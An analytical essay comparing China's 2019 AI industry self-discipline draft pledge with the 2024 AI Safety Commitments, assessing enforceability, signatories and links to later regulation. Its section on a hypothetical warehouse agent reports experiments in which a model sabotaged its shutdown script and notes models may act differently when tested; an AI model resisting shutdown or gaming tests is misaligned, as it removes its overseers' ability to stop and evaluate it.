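# China's 2019 AI Industry Self-Discipline Pledge and the AI Safety Commitments of 2024

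## The alliance and its draft pledge of 2019

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟) is a Chinese consortium of companies, universities and research institutes that began work in October 2017. On 31 May 2019 it published a draft code of conduct for the country's AI industry, the Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline (人工智能行业自律公约), which some translators call a "self-discipline convention". In December 2024 the alliance issued a second text, a set of AI safety commitments. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories.

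The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs the alliance as its secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, as Wang reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). A former MIIT vice-minister attended the alliance's February 2026 plenary as chair of its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

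The alliance has three tiers of member organisations. In mid-2019 it had more than 250 regular members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the draft with a short introduction. The vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University. Luong and Arnold found in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021) that the membership list had grown to 567 names by March 2020, 511 of them companies.

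Self-discipline (自律) is the Chinese policy term for industry self-regulation, which a body close to the state usually organises. The word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to pick one or print both. ChinAI's newsletter translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, prints both, and New America writes "secure/safe" throughout. An English reader who sees only "safety" may think of accidents and miss that the same clause covers tampering and data theft.

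Other Chinese bodies also published AI principles that spring. On 25 May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 17 June, an expert committee of the science ministry published eight principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English.

### Aims and principles

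The preamble of the Joint Pledge presents its commitments as those of "enterprises, universities, research institutes, and industry organizations" working on AI. The pledge has 18 articles in four chapters.

Articles 1 to 4 set out aims for AI development. It should respect human freedom and dignity and not weaken or replace humanity's position. It should also raise well-being, avoid bias against particular groups, and neither worsen existing dangers nor create new ones through abuse. The grammatical subject of each article is "the development of artificial intelligence", never a company. Nobody in particular holds these obligations, so it is hard to see how a company could break them. Article 3 covers fairness but gives no measure of disadvantage that a critic could use to argue that a product violates it.

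The duties start with Article 5, on "secure/safe and controllable" systems. Signatories would keep their systems safe, reliable and controllable throughout the lifecycle, evaluate safety and potential risks, and continually improve robustness and resistance to tampering. They would also ensure that humans can supervise a system and take it over promptly, to avoid harm from a loss of control.

The takeover clause is the closest the draft comes to a safety requirement that an outsider could test. An inspector with access to a driverless car or a factory robot can check whether the override works. It is less clear what taking over a credit-scoring model or a recommendation feed would mean, and the draft sets no time limit for "promptly". The evaluation clause is harder to check. A company that never evaluated anything would be in breach, but outsiders would not know, because companies have no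 duty to publish their evaluations or even keep a record of them. Neither the Beijing principles nor the expert committee's text has a takeover clause, although both share much of the vocabulary of robustness and controllability, so the industry draft went further on this point. It is uncertain what kind of lost control the drafters had in mind, but the wording fits a vehicle that stops responding to its driver.

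Article 6 would commit signatories to being able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decision process, its data structures and even its developers' intentions. They would also have to make the system's logic, decisions and results explainable, predictable, traceable and verifiable. On a literal reading, almost every deep-learning product of 2019 would have failed this standard. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes deep neural networks as black boxes that their own developers cannot fully understand. It adds that checking even simple properties of a network's behaviour is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves the problem efficiently in general, and that there was little research on tracing how a model reached its results.

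A third party could easily show that any company had breached Article 6. But the article begins with an instruction to improve transparency "continuously", so an accused company could always reply that it was improving. The expert committee was more candid about the state of the art, writing that AI systems should "gradually achieve" auditability and traceability. Traceability is probably the part of Article 6 that an auditor could use, since someone with a company's logs can check whether the company can reproduce a particular decision, but the draft gives no one a right to see those logs.

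Article 7, on privacy, says that the collection of personal information must be legal, legitimate and necessary, and that minors should receive stronger protection. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already contained the same three tests. A regulator could therefore establish a breach under that law, and the pledge would add little.

Article 8, on liability, would have signatories make clear each party's rights and obligations at every stage, from research and design through manufacturing to operation and services, so that the responsible party can be identified promptly when harm occurs. Outsiders cannot check this before an accident, because the division of responsibility is set out in private contracts. If a supplier and an operator then spend months blaming each other after an accident, the victim can see that they had not settled the question beforehand.

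The same article encourages companies to "innovate in insurance mechanisms" under existing law, to spread the social risks of AI. This part only asks signatories to advocate this, so no company could break it. The idea may have been slow to take hold. Two years later, CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with a research arm of the retailer JD.com, still recommended developing commercial AI insurance.

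Article 9 calls for diverse research teams, comprehensive training data, and continual testing of algorithms so that they do not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. This is easier to check than most of the draft, because a researcher can feed comparable cases into a system and compare the results across groups without the company's help. Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the German think tank MERICS, points out that Chinese companies' ethics pledges often contrast starkly with their sales of facial recognition and ethnic-minority analytics to the police. Outside investigators were able to document such products, but the pledge was unlikely to stop the sales, because the customer was the state and the pledge's custodian is a ministry think tank.

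### Activities

The third chapter moves from how systems should behave to what organisations should do. Under Article 10, the most focused on institutions of the chapter's five articles, signatories would build ethical principles into all their AI activities and "implement ethical reviews". They would also promote self-governance, write norms of behaviour for practitioners, and "progressively build and strengthen industry supervision mechanisms".

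Whether a company holds ethics reviews is in principle a yes-or-no question, but the draft leaves open who conducts a review, which products need one, whether a bad result can stop a launch and whether anyone outside the company hears of it. A company could therefore comply just by having someone sign a form. Outsiders can learn little even about a company that has an ethics committee on paper, such as Megvii, a facial recognition company and AIIA member. Megvii was one of the few companies to create such a body. The committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure. According to Arcesati, one of the international members on its published list said he had never joined, and it remained unclear what, if anything, the committee had changed.

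Much of the draft depends on Article 11, which asks signatories to help write international, national and industry standards, to "enhance the measurability" of principles such as controllability, explainability and privacy, and to build the capacity to assess them. The drafters presumably did not think these principles were already measurable. If standards with thresholds and test methods had followed, an outsider could have held a company to Articles 5, 6 and 9 with some precision.

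Compliance with Article 11 can be checked only in part. Standards bodies commonly name the organisations that contributed to a document, so a company's complete absence would be visible. But the article sets no minimum level of participation, and no single company can be blamed if a principle remains unmeasurable. The article suited the alliance, which had ten working groups, one of them on standardisation. Luong and Arnold report that the alliance had also argued that authoritative third-party platforms such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. In 2021, two years after the draft pledge, CAICT still described turning abstract principles into concrete practice as an urgent task for industry.

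Articles 12 and 13 are less related to safety. Signatories would encourage open source and the sharing of data and tools, and try to break up "data islands and platform monopolies". They would also educate the public about AI and retrain workers whose jobs it has replaced. The passage on monopolies is curious because Alibaba and Tencent are among the alliance's vice-chairs. It doesn't define a monopoly, and the expert committee's principles have a similar line, so it may have been standard language at the time.

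Under Article 14, signatories would "continually strengthen research on the potential risks" of AI development while carrying out the pledge, and would keep improving. The article sets no budget, specifies no research topic and does not require signatories to publish. One internal memo a year would arguably satisfy it. An outsider could prove a breach only by showing that a company had done no risk research at all, which would be hard without inside access. The other two texts of that spring are slightly more specific about what to study. The expert committee refers to future risks from "increasingly advanced AI", and the Beijing principles call for long-term research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, neither of which the Joint Pledge mentions.

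### Signatories

The drafters evidently expected organisations to sign, since Article 15 refers to the "signatory units of this Joint Pledge", a term that appears nowhere else in the draft. Members and the public could comment until 30 June 2019. Midway through the comment period, the translators at New America wrote that the release did not make clear whether all AIIA members would sign a final version.

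No final version, signing event or list of signatories is known, so there is currently no basis for saying that any company signed. The alliance may have adopted a text or collected signatures without announcing it, though that would have been odd for a document that invites public supervision.

Arcesati calls the pledge an industry commitment to self-regulation and counts it among three "seminal" Chinese AI texts, with the Beijing principles and the expert committee's principles. But her source for the pledge is the translation of the draft, and she names no signatories. Wu and colleagues' survey of the field cites the Beijing principles, the expert committee's principles and even Tencent's corporate principles, but not the Joint Pledge. The survey was selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that the draft went no further.

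Joining the alliance was not the same as signing the pledge. Nothing in the draft makes it binding on members, and organisations had other reasons to join, such as conferences, training programmes and access to investors. Luong and Arnold found two members with very little AI activity, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and the device maker Phicomm, and 27 of the member companies were foreign. Treating every member as a party to the pledge would attribute a promise about human takeover of AI systems to firms that may never have built such systems.

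A second alliance, which endorsed a different document, is easily confused with the AIIA. The Beijing principles did have formal endorsers on the day of their release, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA). China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) described the industry participant only as "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent" and did not list the firms as endorsers in their own right. But the three firms also belonged to the AIIA, whose draft appeared six days later, so someone working from press reports could easily conclude that they had signed the Joint Pledge.

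Chinese industry bodies publish signatories' names when they have them. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact on personal data and AI agents, and TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first signatories. The comparison is loose because this is a different association acting seven years later, but it makes it less likely that a long list of prominent signatories to the 2019 pledge existed and went unreported.

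### Enforcement

Even if signed, the draft would have been difficult to enforce. Its only provision for enforcement is a passage in Article 10 on industry supervision, which commits signatories to build mechanisms "progressively" but sets no deadline and names no body to operate them. Because this duty falls on the signatories collectively, no single company would be in default if the mechanisms were never built.

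The final chapter adds little. In Article 15, the signatories promise to obey laws, regulations and state provisions on AI, which already bound them and could be enforced without the pledge. Article 16 encourages companies, universities and individuals to practise the pledge together and "accept society's supervision", but there is no channel for that supervision, such as an office for customer complaints or a right for journalists to receive answers. Article 17 supports organisations that want to write self-discipline norms for particular sectors. The alliance produced a separate pledge for recommendation algorithms, for example.

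Article 18 makes the AIIA responsible for drafting, revising and interpreting the text. If a company were accused of breaking Article 5, the alliance would decide what Article 5 meant, even though some of the companies most likely to be accused were its own vice-chairs. This arrangement is common in industry codes, but other codes often limit the organization's discretion with an independent panel or a published procedure, both of which the draft lacks.

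The draft lacks basic provisions. It does not require companies to report on what they have done, and it does not provide for audits. It has no complaints procedure and no penalties, not even a public reprimand or expulsion from the pledge or the alliance. It also has no rules for joining or withdrawing, which one would expect in a text ready for signature.

The alliance had some means of pressure that the draft did not use. It ran national competitions whose finalists typically received venture capital, tax benefits and research subsidies. Luong and Arnold cite iDeepWise, which won the alliance's medical AI contest in 2018. The company received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund, roughly 4 million US dollars in total. The alliance could have required entrants to adhere to the pledge. This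 would have put pressure on start-ups, whose survival can depend on that much money, but very little on Baidu or Huawei.

It is debatable how much the state's presence makes up for the missing clauses. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises held nearly half of the vice-chair seats in 2020, and four central agencies backed the alliance's founding, including MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company might well follow a voluntary code from such a body for fear of displeasing officials who also grant licences and buy its products. But officials can apply that pressure without a pledge, and for purposes unrelated to safety. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance's activities reflect central government priorities, possibly more than those of industry where the two differ. If they are right, the draft was most useful to a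 company in 2019 as an early indication of what regulators might later require.

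## From voluntary pledges to binding rules, 2019 to 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was already using the alliance to prepare for regulation when the draft Joint Pledge came out. In early 2019 it had the AIIA create a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a history for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gives the fullest account of the committee.

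The CAC needed outside help because it had plenty of experience in controlling online content but limited expertise in AI. Its expertise was still far short of what it needed when companies began to register their algorithms in 2022. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting where CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that staff of ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, resorted to metaphors.

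### The committee's tools

The committee chose three subjects for its first year: recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user of an app sees; deepfakes, which are highly realistic images or sounds made with AI; and "content security", which mostly meant using AI to detect illegal material.

The committee held seminars and workshops with academics, think tanks and the large platform companies. It drafted an "industry self-discipline pledge" for recommendation algorithms, separate from the Joint Pledge, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". Sheehan does not name any companies that signed it.

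The committee also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance offered a voluntary evaluation and certification for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems, which grew out of those requirements. The AIIA and CAICT sell or provide many such services, for products as varied as deep-learning software and facial recognition turnstiles, but it is unclear whether companies paid for this one. A certificate did not fully protect a company from legal trouble, but it helped the company sell to government buyers and gave it some idea of where regulation was heading. The alliance could also refuse to certify a company that fell short, a sanction it did not have under the Joint Pledge, but a company with a weak system could choose not to apply.

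The work on deepfakes was at an earlier stage. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations. It also started drafting methods for evaluating detection tools and built a prototype system for "fabricated video management", about which little is known.

Much of this comes from a slide deck that the alliance posted on its website in 2020, which Sheehan links to along with archived AIIA pages. The deck is good evidence of what the committee produced, but it is the committee's own summary, so it is poor evidence of how much the CAC used the work or whether companies changed anything in response.

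### Users' right to choose

The promise to respect users' right to choose began as a voluntary commitment and later became a legal duty as well. The committee's pledge stated it only as a general principle, so a company could have claimed to honour it because users could delete the app.

In December 2019 the CAC issued binding rules on online content, available in English in Hao's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. Platforms that personalise their feeds must actively present content classed as positive, resist content classed as negative and never show content classed as illegal. The rules also require platforms to respect users' "right to make selections" but, as Sheehan points out, do not explain what that means in practice.

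The CAC answered that question in its rules on recommendation algorithms. It published a draft in August 2021, and the final version, issued jointly with MIIT and two other agencies, took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 gives platforms two ways to comply. They can offer recommendations that do not target the user's individual characteristics, presumably including the same popular items shown to everyone. Or they can provide a convenient switch that turns recommendations off, and must stop recommending as soon as a user turns them off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that a platform uses to profile them. If an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, the platform must give that user an explanation.

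Anyone with a phone can check whether the switch exists and works, so Article 17 is far easier to test than the pledge was. The rules also fill several gaps in the Joint Pledge by requiring platforms to set up complaint channels with response deadlines, preserve network records and cooperate with official inspections.

A company that breaks Article 17 first faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, regulators can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,500 to $15,000). The fine is trivial for a large platform, but suspension is a greater threat because a news app that cannot publish anything new will soon lose its readers.

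It is uncertain how much of this goes back to the pledge. The CAC ordered the committee's creation, the committee drafted a pledge with the words about choice, and the later rules contain a right of choice. Those facts are well established, but it is an inference that the rule-makers took the idea from the pledge. Even the order of events is unclear, because the slide deck covers the committee's whole first year and the pledge may have come before or after the CAC's work on the content rules. A draft of those rules that was out for comment in 2019 already required recommendation systems to have "mechanisms for manual intervention and override", according to Digital Watch's *Chinese regulators to impose obligations for AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. Article 11 of the 2022 rules again pairs manual intervention with "autonomous user choice", so the CAC could have been building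 on its own earlier text. Since the CAC also commissioned the committee, similar wording in the pledge and the rules may only mean that both reflect what the CAC wanted.

The off switch attracted attention when it took effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the provisions a world first but also discussed the difficulties of implementing them. Four years later the CAC was again collecting promises. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reported that 14 platforms for shopping, travel and other everyday services had made 139 commitments on algorithms and carried out 63 changes in a CAC campaign. The travel site Qunar, for example, promised stronger consent mechanisms for personalised recommendations. By then China had binding rules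 and an active regulator, so a company that ignored its promises took a greater risk than it would have in 2019.

### Was the Joint Pledge the foundation of the rules?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, attributes more influence to the alliance. He writes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials offered recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created the "Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge". He says the recommendations formed the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Based on this precedent, he suggests that the 2024 Commitments could also foreshadow regulation.

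Singer has probably treated two pledges as one. "Joint Pledge" is New America's English name for the general draft of May 2019, which does not mention recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or users' right to choose. The rest of his description, including the working groups, the two years and the two technologies, fits the Cyberspace Technical Committee. The Chinese term he uses, 行业自律公约, means "industry self-discipline pledge" and could refer to either document. In a history published by the same think tank eleven months earlier, Sheehan credits the committee and its narrower pledge with a preparatory role but does not mention the Joint Pledge.

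No known source connects the committee's pledge to the Joint Pledge, and the CAC had asked for the committee before the alliance published its general draft. The two might still be indirectly linked if the committee's pledge was one of the sector norms that Article 17 of the Joint Pledge encourages.

The contents of the rules also give little support to Singer's case. Both the Joint Pledge and the 2022 algorithm rules call for ethics reviews, but that idea is general enough to have come from many places. The Joint Pledge also calls for companies to test their algorithms for discrimination, but the 2022 rules took a different approach. The CAC's 2021 draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", and DigiChina's list of changes notes that the final version dropped those words. The final version did keep a ban on unreasonable differences in prices and other trading terms. If the Joint Pledge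 had been the foundation for the rules, its influence should have shown in their treatment of discrimination, among other places.

Even with the name corrected, the weaker claim that the committee's work was the foundation goes further than Sheehan does. He calls the committee's pledges, standards and certifications "a rough sketch" of where the rules on recommendation algorithms were headed, and says the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible interventions. He also documents several causes unrelated to the alliance.

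The oldest was the Communist Party's alarm over Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The party's newspaper, the People's Daily, rebutted him within weeks. In September 2017 its website criticized recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, ending with a call for self-discipline by companies and better regulation by the government. The party had therefore settled on its main complaint, that an algorithm rather than a responsible person was choosing the news, before the alliance began work in October 2017. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

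Deepfakes became a public issue in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama. Legislators soon proposed a ban on using technology to infringe a person's likeness. That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November, the CAC issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on false video and audio. The committee only began collecting examples of deepfake software two months later. The deepfake half of Singer's claim is therefore the weaker one, because the CAC required labels before the committee had done much work on the subject.

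Journalism influenced another part of the algorithm rules. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights and some died. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it had led to the clause protecting workers whose pay and schedules depend on an algorithm. This is better evidence of influence than any available for the committee's pledge, because it comes from people involved in the drafting.

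Tencent's influence on the rules is less certain. In a May 2020 report, its research institute argued that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC used the term in its 2022 rules, which took effect in January 2023 and require providers to watermark AI-generated content. How the term reached the drafters is unknown. If Tencent supplied it, the lobbying may have partly backfired, since both the report and the rules covered far more than face-swapping.

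The CAC was losing patience with self-regulation at the time. It had left much to companies between 2015 and 2019 but took a far more hands-on approach from 2020 to 2022. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of internet issues that needed legislation. After that, binding rules were likely regardless of what the alliance had drafted. The alliance's committee may have helped to shape the technical detail, but calling its work a "foundation" for the rules overstates its role.

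### From principles to technical criteria

The Joint Pledge left a clearer trace in CAICT's own work. In July 2021, CAICT and JD.com's research arm published a white paper on trustworthy AI that was meant to turn general principles into engineering practice. According to its preface, it sets out ways to achieve AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable, "with privacy protection, clear responsibilities, and diversity and tolerance". These are the subjects of Articles 5 to 9 of the Joint Pledge, in the same order. The resemblance is too close to be an accident, but CAICT may simply have reused an outline it already had.

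CAICT also appears to cite the pledge in the white paper, through an AIIA file from August 2019. The comment period on the draft had ended by then, so the file could be a final version, but it could also be the draft uploaded later. Even a final version would not by itself show that anyone had signed.

Trustworthy AI has no agreed definition, as MacroPolo (2021) noted in a commentary on the white paper, but it is among the more technical approaches to AI's effects on society. For privacy and security, the white paper recommends greater use of federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Differential privacy limits what a system's output can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Its standard definition requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability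 of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 148 at ε = 5.

An auditor can hold a company to a stated value of ε, which is an advance on a promise to "strengthen privacy protection", but someone still has to decide which value is acceptable. The white paper's core concerns of stability, explainability and fairness are harder to reduce to a number. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

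CAICT, the think tank that runs the alliance, did not expect technical methods to be enough. Its white paper, published two years after the alliance drafted the pledge, also recommends more legislation on trustworthy AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence.

Numerical thresholds eventually came through the state's standards system. The CAC and other regulators issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. In practice, they began to treat algorithm registration more like licensing, accepting a registration only once they were satisfied that the model was safe. That October, a Chinese standards body proposed specific tests. Each training dataset would have to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts would have to be acceptable. An outsider with access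 to the data and the model could check both figures. But they mainly measure political and social content, and neither measures whether a human could take control of a malfunctioning system.

### The safety committee of 2023

The alliance founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee in September 2023, between the interim rules and the proposed tests. Its tasks were to support policy, build basic infrastructure and work with others on AI safety and security. Its head was Shi Lin, a director at CAICT who had also led the Cyberspace Technical Committee. Sheehan thought the new committee worth watching as a guide to future regulation, and Shi's earlier role is a good reason to agree. However, the CAC had ordered the Cyberspace Technical Committee and given it a subject, while no comparable order is known for the new committee, whose remit was also much wider than online content. In December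 2023 the new committee previewed an updated AI risk management framework, which it planned to build on in 2024.

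## The safety commitments of December 2024 compared with the 2019 pledge

Fifteen months after founding its safety committee, the alliance published another general code for the AI industry, this time with signatories. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, the "2024 Commitments"), according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. CAICT drafted the text and released it through the alliance.

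### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and security and forms a specialised team to assess risks. The company also sets "realistic safety risk baselines", takes appropriate safety measures for its open-source work, and manages risk throughout development and deployment. The appointment is easy to check because anyone can ask a company for the leader's name. The baselines are less useful because the text does not define them. A company could set one at a level its current model already meets, and the text includes no rule for what should happen to a model that falls short.

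Under Commitment II, a company has experts test a model before releasing or updating it, using simulation and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company that starts red-teaming only after release has broken this commitment, and its own records would show it. But the commitment sets no pass mark, so a company may release a model that did badly. It also doesn't define "update", which leaves unclear whether a chatbot that its developer adjusts every week must be tested each time.

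The 2024 Commitments do not mention the AI Safety Benchmark that the alliance and CAICT had launched in April 2024, though the alliance could have prescribed it as a test. The benchmark covered content security, data security and ethics, and some of its questions tested whether a model shows "anti-humanity inclinations". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes the benchmark as mostly about content.

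Commitments III and IV concern the security side of 安全, keeping intruders out. Companies commit to detecting and dealing with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by planting false or harmful material in its training data. They also commit to encrypting operational data and restricting access to it, to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the databases that users upload. They will monitor software and hardware infrastructure, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and report the weaknesses they find, although the text does not specify who receives the reports. They will also prepare for incidents by setting emergency procedures and clear accountability, and make improvements afterwards. These commitments are the most concrete part of the document, probably because cybersecurity teams have done such work for decades.

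Under Commitment V, companies should disclose their safety measures and give clear information about a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations. They can warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. Few people read service agreements, so a company could comply without most of its users learning about the risks.

Commitment VI covers research on frontier risks. Companies commit to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. They also commit to share the findings publicly. The alliance held workshops with CAICT in late 2024 on agent safety, including cyberattacks by agents, and announced plans for norms on assessing it.

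None of the six commitments has a deadline, and the document has no penalties, audits or complaints procedure. Concordia AI nevertheless calls the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken.

### The signatories

AGORA gives the companies' registered names in English, which hide several of the best-known firms. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. Under their familiar names, the first signatories were:

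- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance;
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime;
- the security company 360;
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

The text does not specify whether a signature binds the rest of a corporate group. Volcano Engine signed but ByteDance did not, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover ByteDance's consumer apps.

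The list of signatories is strong but has gaps. It omits ZTE, a vice-chair of the alliance in 2019, as well as Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest, whose chief executives spoke alongside Zhipu's at a Beijing conference in June 2024 as heads of leading language-model start-ups. At that conference, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", so indifference to the risks is a poor explanation for their absence. Any of the four companies may have joined later, since CAICT's governance report of January 2026 counts 22 signatories without naming the newcomers.

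### Gains and losses since 2019

The Joint Pledge was a draft code of ethics for everyone who works on AI, while the 2024 Commitments are a list of safety tasks for companies.

| Subject | Joint Pledge (2019 draft) | 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Open to companies, universities, research institutes and industry bodies; none known | Companies; 17 named at the launch |
| Scope | All AI, from research to services | AI models, their data and their infrastructure, with extra attention to large models |
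| Safety testing | Evaluate safety and potential risks, at no stated time | Red-team models before release or update; run regular penetration tests |
| Human control | Ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over | Assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| Transparency | Make decisions explainable, traceable and reproducible | Publish capabilities, limitations, risks and safety measures |
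| Fairness | Test algorithms continually for discrimination; diversify teams and data | Assess bias and discrimination in frontier applications |
| Labour and education | Retrain displaced workers; educate the public | Nothing |
| Liability | Settle each party's responsibility in advance; encourage new forms of insurance | Assign accountability for infrastructure incidents |
| Openness | Encourage open source and sharing; try to break platform monopolies | Take safety measures for open-source work; share research findings |
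| Supervision | Accept society's supervision; the alliance interprets the text | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders"; no body interprets the text |

The 2024 commitments improve on the 2019 pledge mostly by specifying who does the safety work and when. A company now needs a responsible leader, a team, a round of tests before each release and a plan for incidents. The new approach to transparency is also more realistic, because any company can publish what its model is for and where it fails, even though large language models are no easier to explain than the systems of 2019.

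The 2024 commitments omit some of the 2019 pledge's topics, such as retraining workers and breaking up platform monopolies, because these have no obvious place in a document about safety. The loss of the pledge's language on liability matters more to the public. Commitment IV covers accountability only in terms of who in a company handles an infrastructure incident, so it offers nothing to a patient misled by a medical chatbot.

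The missing takeover clause is harder to explain. It would have made sense for the agents and robots named in Commitment VI, though perhaps the drafters had chatbots in mind, where a user can take over by closing the window. The official position had not changed either. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line.

### An agent that resists being stopped

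An example illustrates the difference. Suppose a signatory sells an agent that places orders for a warehouse, and the agent sometimes disables its stop command. CAICT's report cites similar behaviour in experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs. The report adds that the OpenAI models in these experiments bypassed or sabotaged the shutdown script even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

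Under Article 5 of the Joint Pledge, the company must ensure that humans can promptly take over the system. If the warehouse manager cannot stop the agent, the company is in breach, however carefully it tested the product. Arguing that the manager could cut the power to the server would be a weak defence if the agent runs in a distant data centre and has placed a hundred orders by the time someone reaches the switch.

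The 2024 Commitments regulate the company's procedures. The company has to red-team the agent before release, but resistance to shutdown is not among the priorities in Commitment II, so a test plan could leave it out. Commitment VI comes closer to covering it, since an agent that will not stop is surely an "uncontrollable element". Neither commitment sets a minimum amount of testing. If the agent resists in 7 percent of runs and the runs are independent, a team that tries ten runs has a 48 percent chance (0.93^10) of seeing no resistance. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

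Even a long series of tests may understate a model's risks, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Dong (2026) points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong argues for continuous checks by independent parties. The 2024 Commitments do not require any outside tester.

If the company does find the fault, Commitment I calls for a process to reduce the risk, Commitment V for a warning to the public, and Commitment VI for publication of the findings. But the company does not have to fix the fault or delay the agent's release. It could try a partial remedy, mention the remaining problem in the model's documentation and start selling the agent, and it would arguably have kept all six commitments. The incident plan in Commitment IV might not apply, because the servers are working normally.

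The 2019 draft was stricter on this point, but the 2024 commitments make it more likely that a company finds the problem before its customers do. A company could reasonably promise both to test for resistance and to keep a working stop control.

### Where the 2024 text came from

The 2024 text does not mention the Joint Pledge. The evidence that it descends from the pledge is that the same alliance published both and that they share some language. Both are presented as self-discipline, put people at the centre of AI development, and invite outside supervision. These phrases are common in Chinese policy documents, however, so they are better evidence of a shared genre than of one text being based on the other. The 2024 text omits the provisions that set the Joint Pledge apart, such as those on human takeover, insurance and retraining.

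The Joint Pledge and the 2024 Commitments may be linked indirectly through CAICT's research. According to its preface, CAICT's 2026 report draws on several of its earlier publications, including the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, which followed the Joint Pledge's outline. But the preface does not list the Joint Pledge as a source, and it describes the sources of the report, not of the Commitments.

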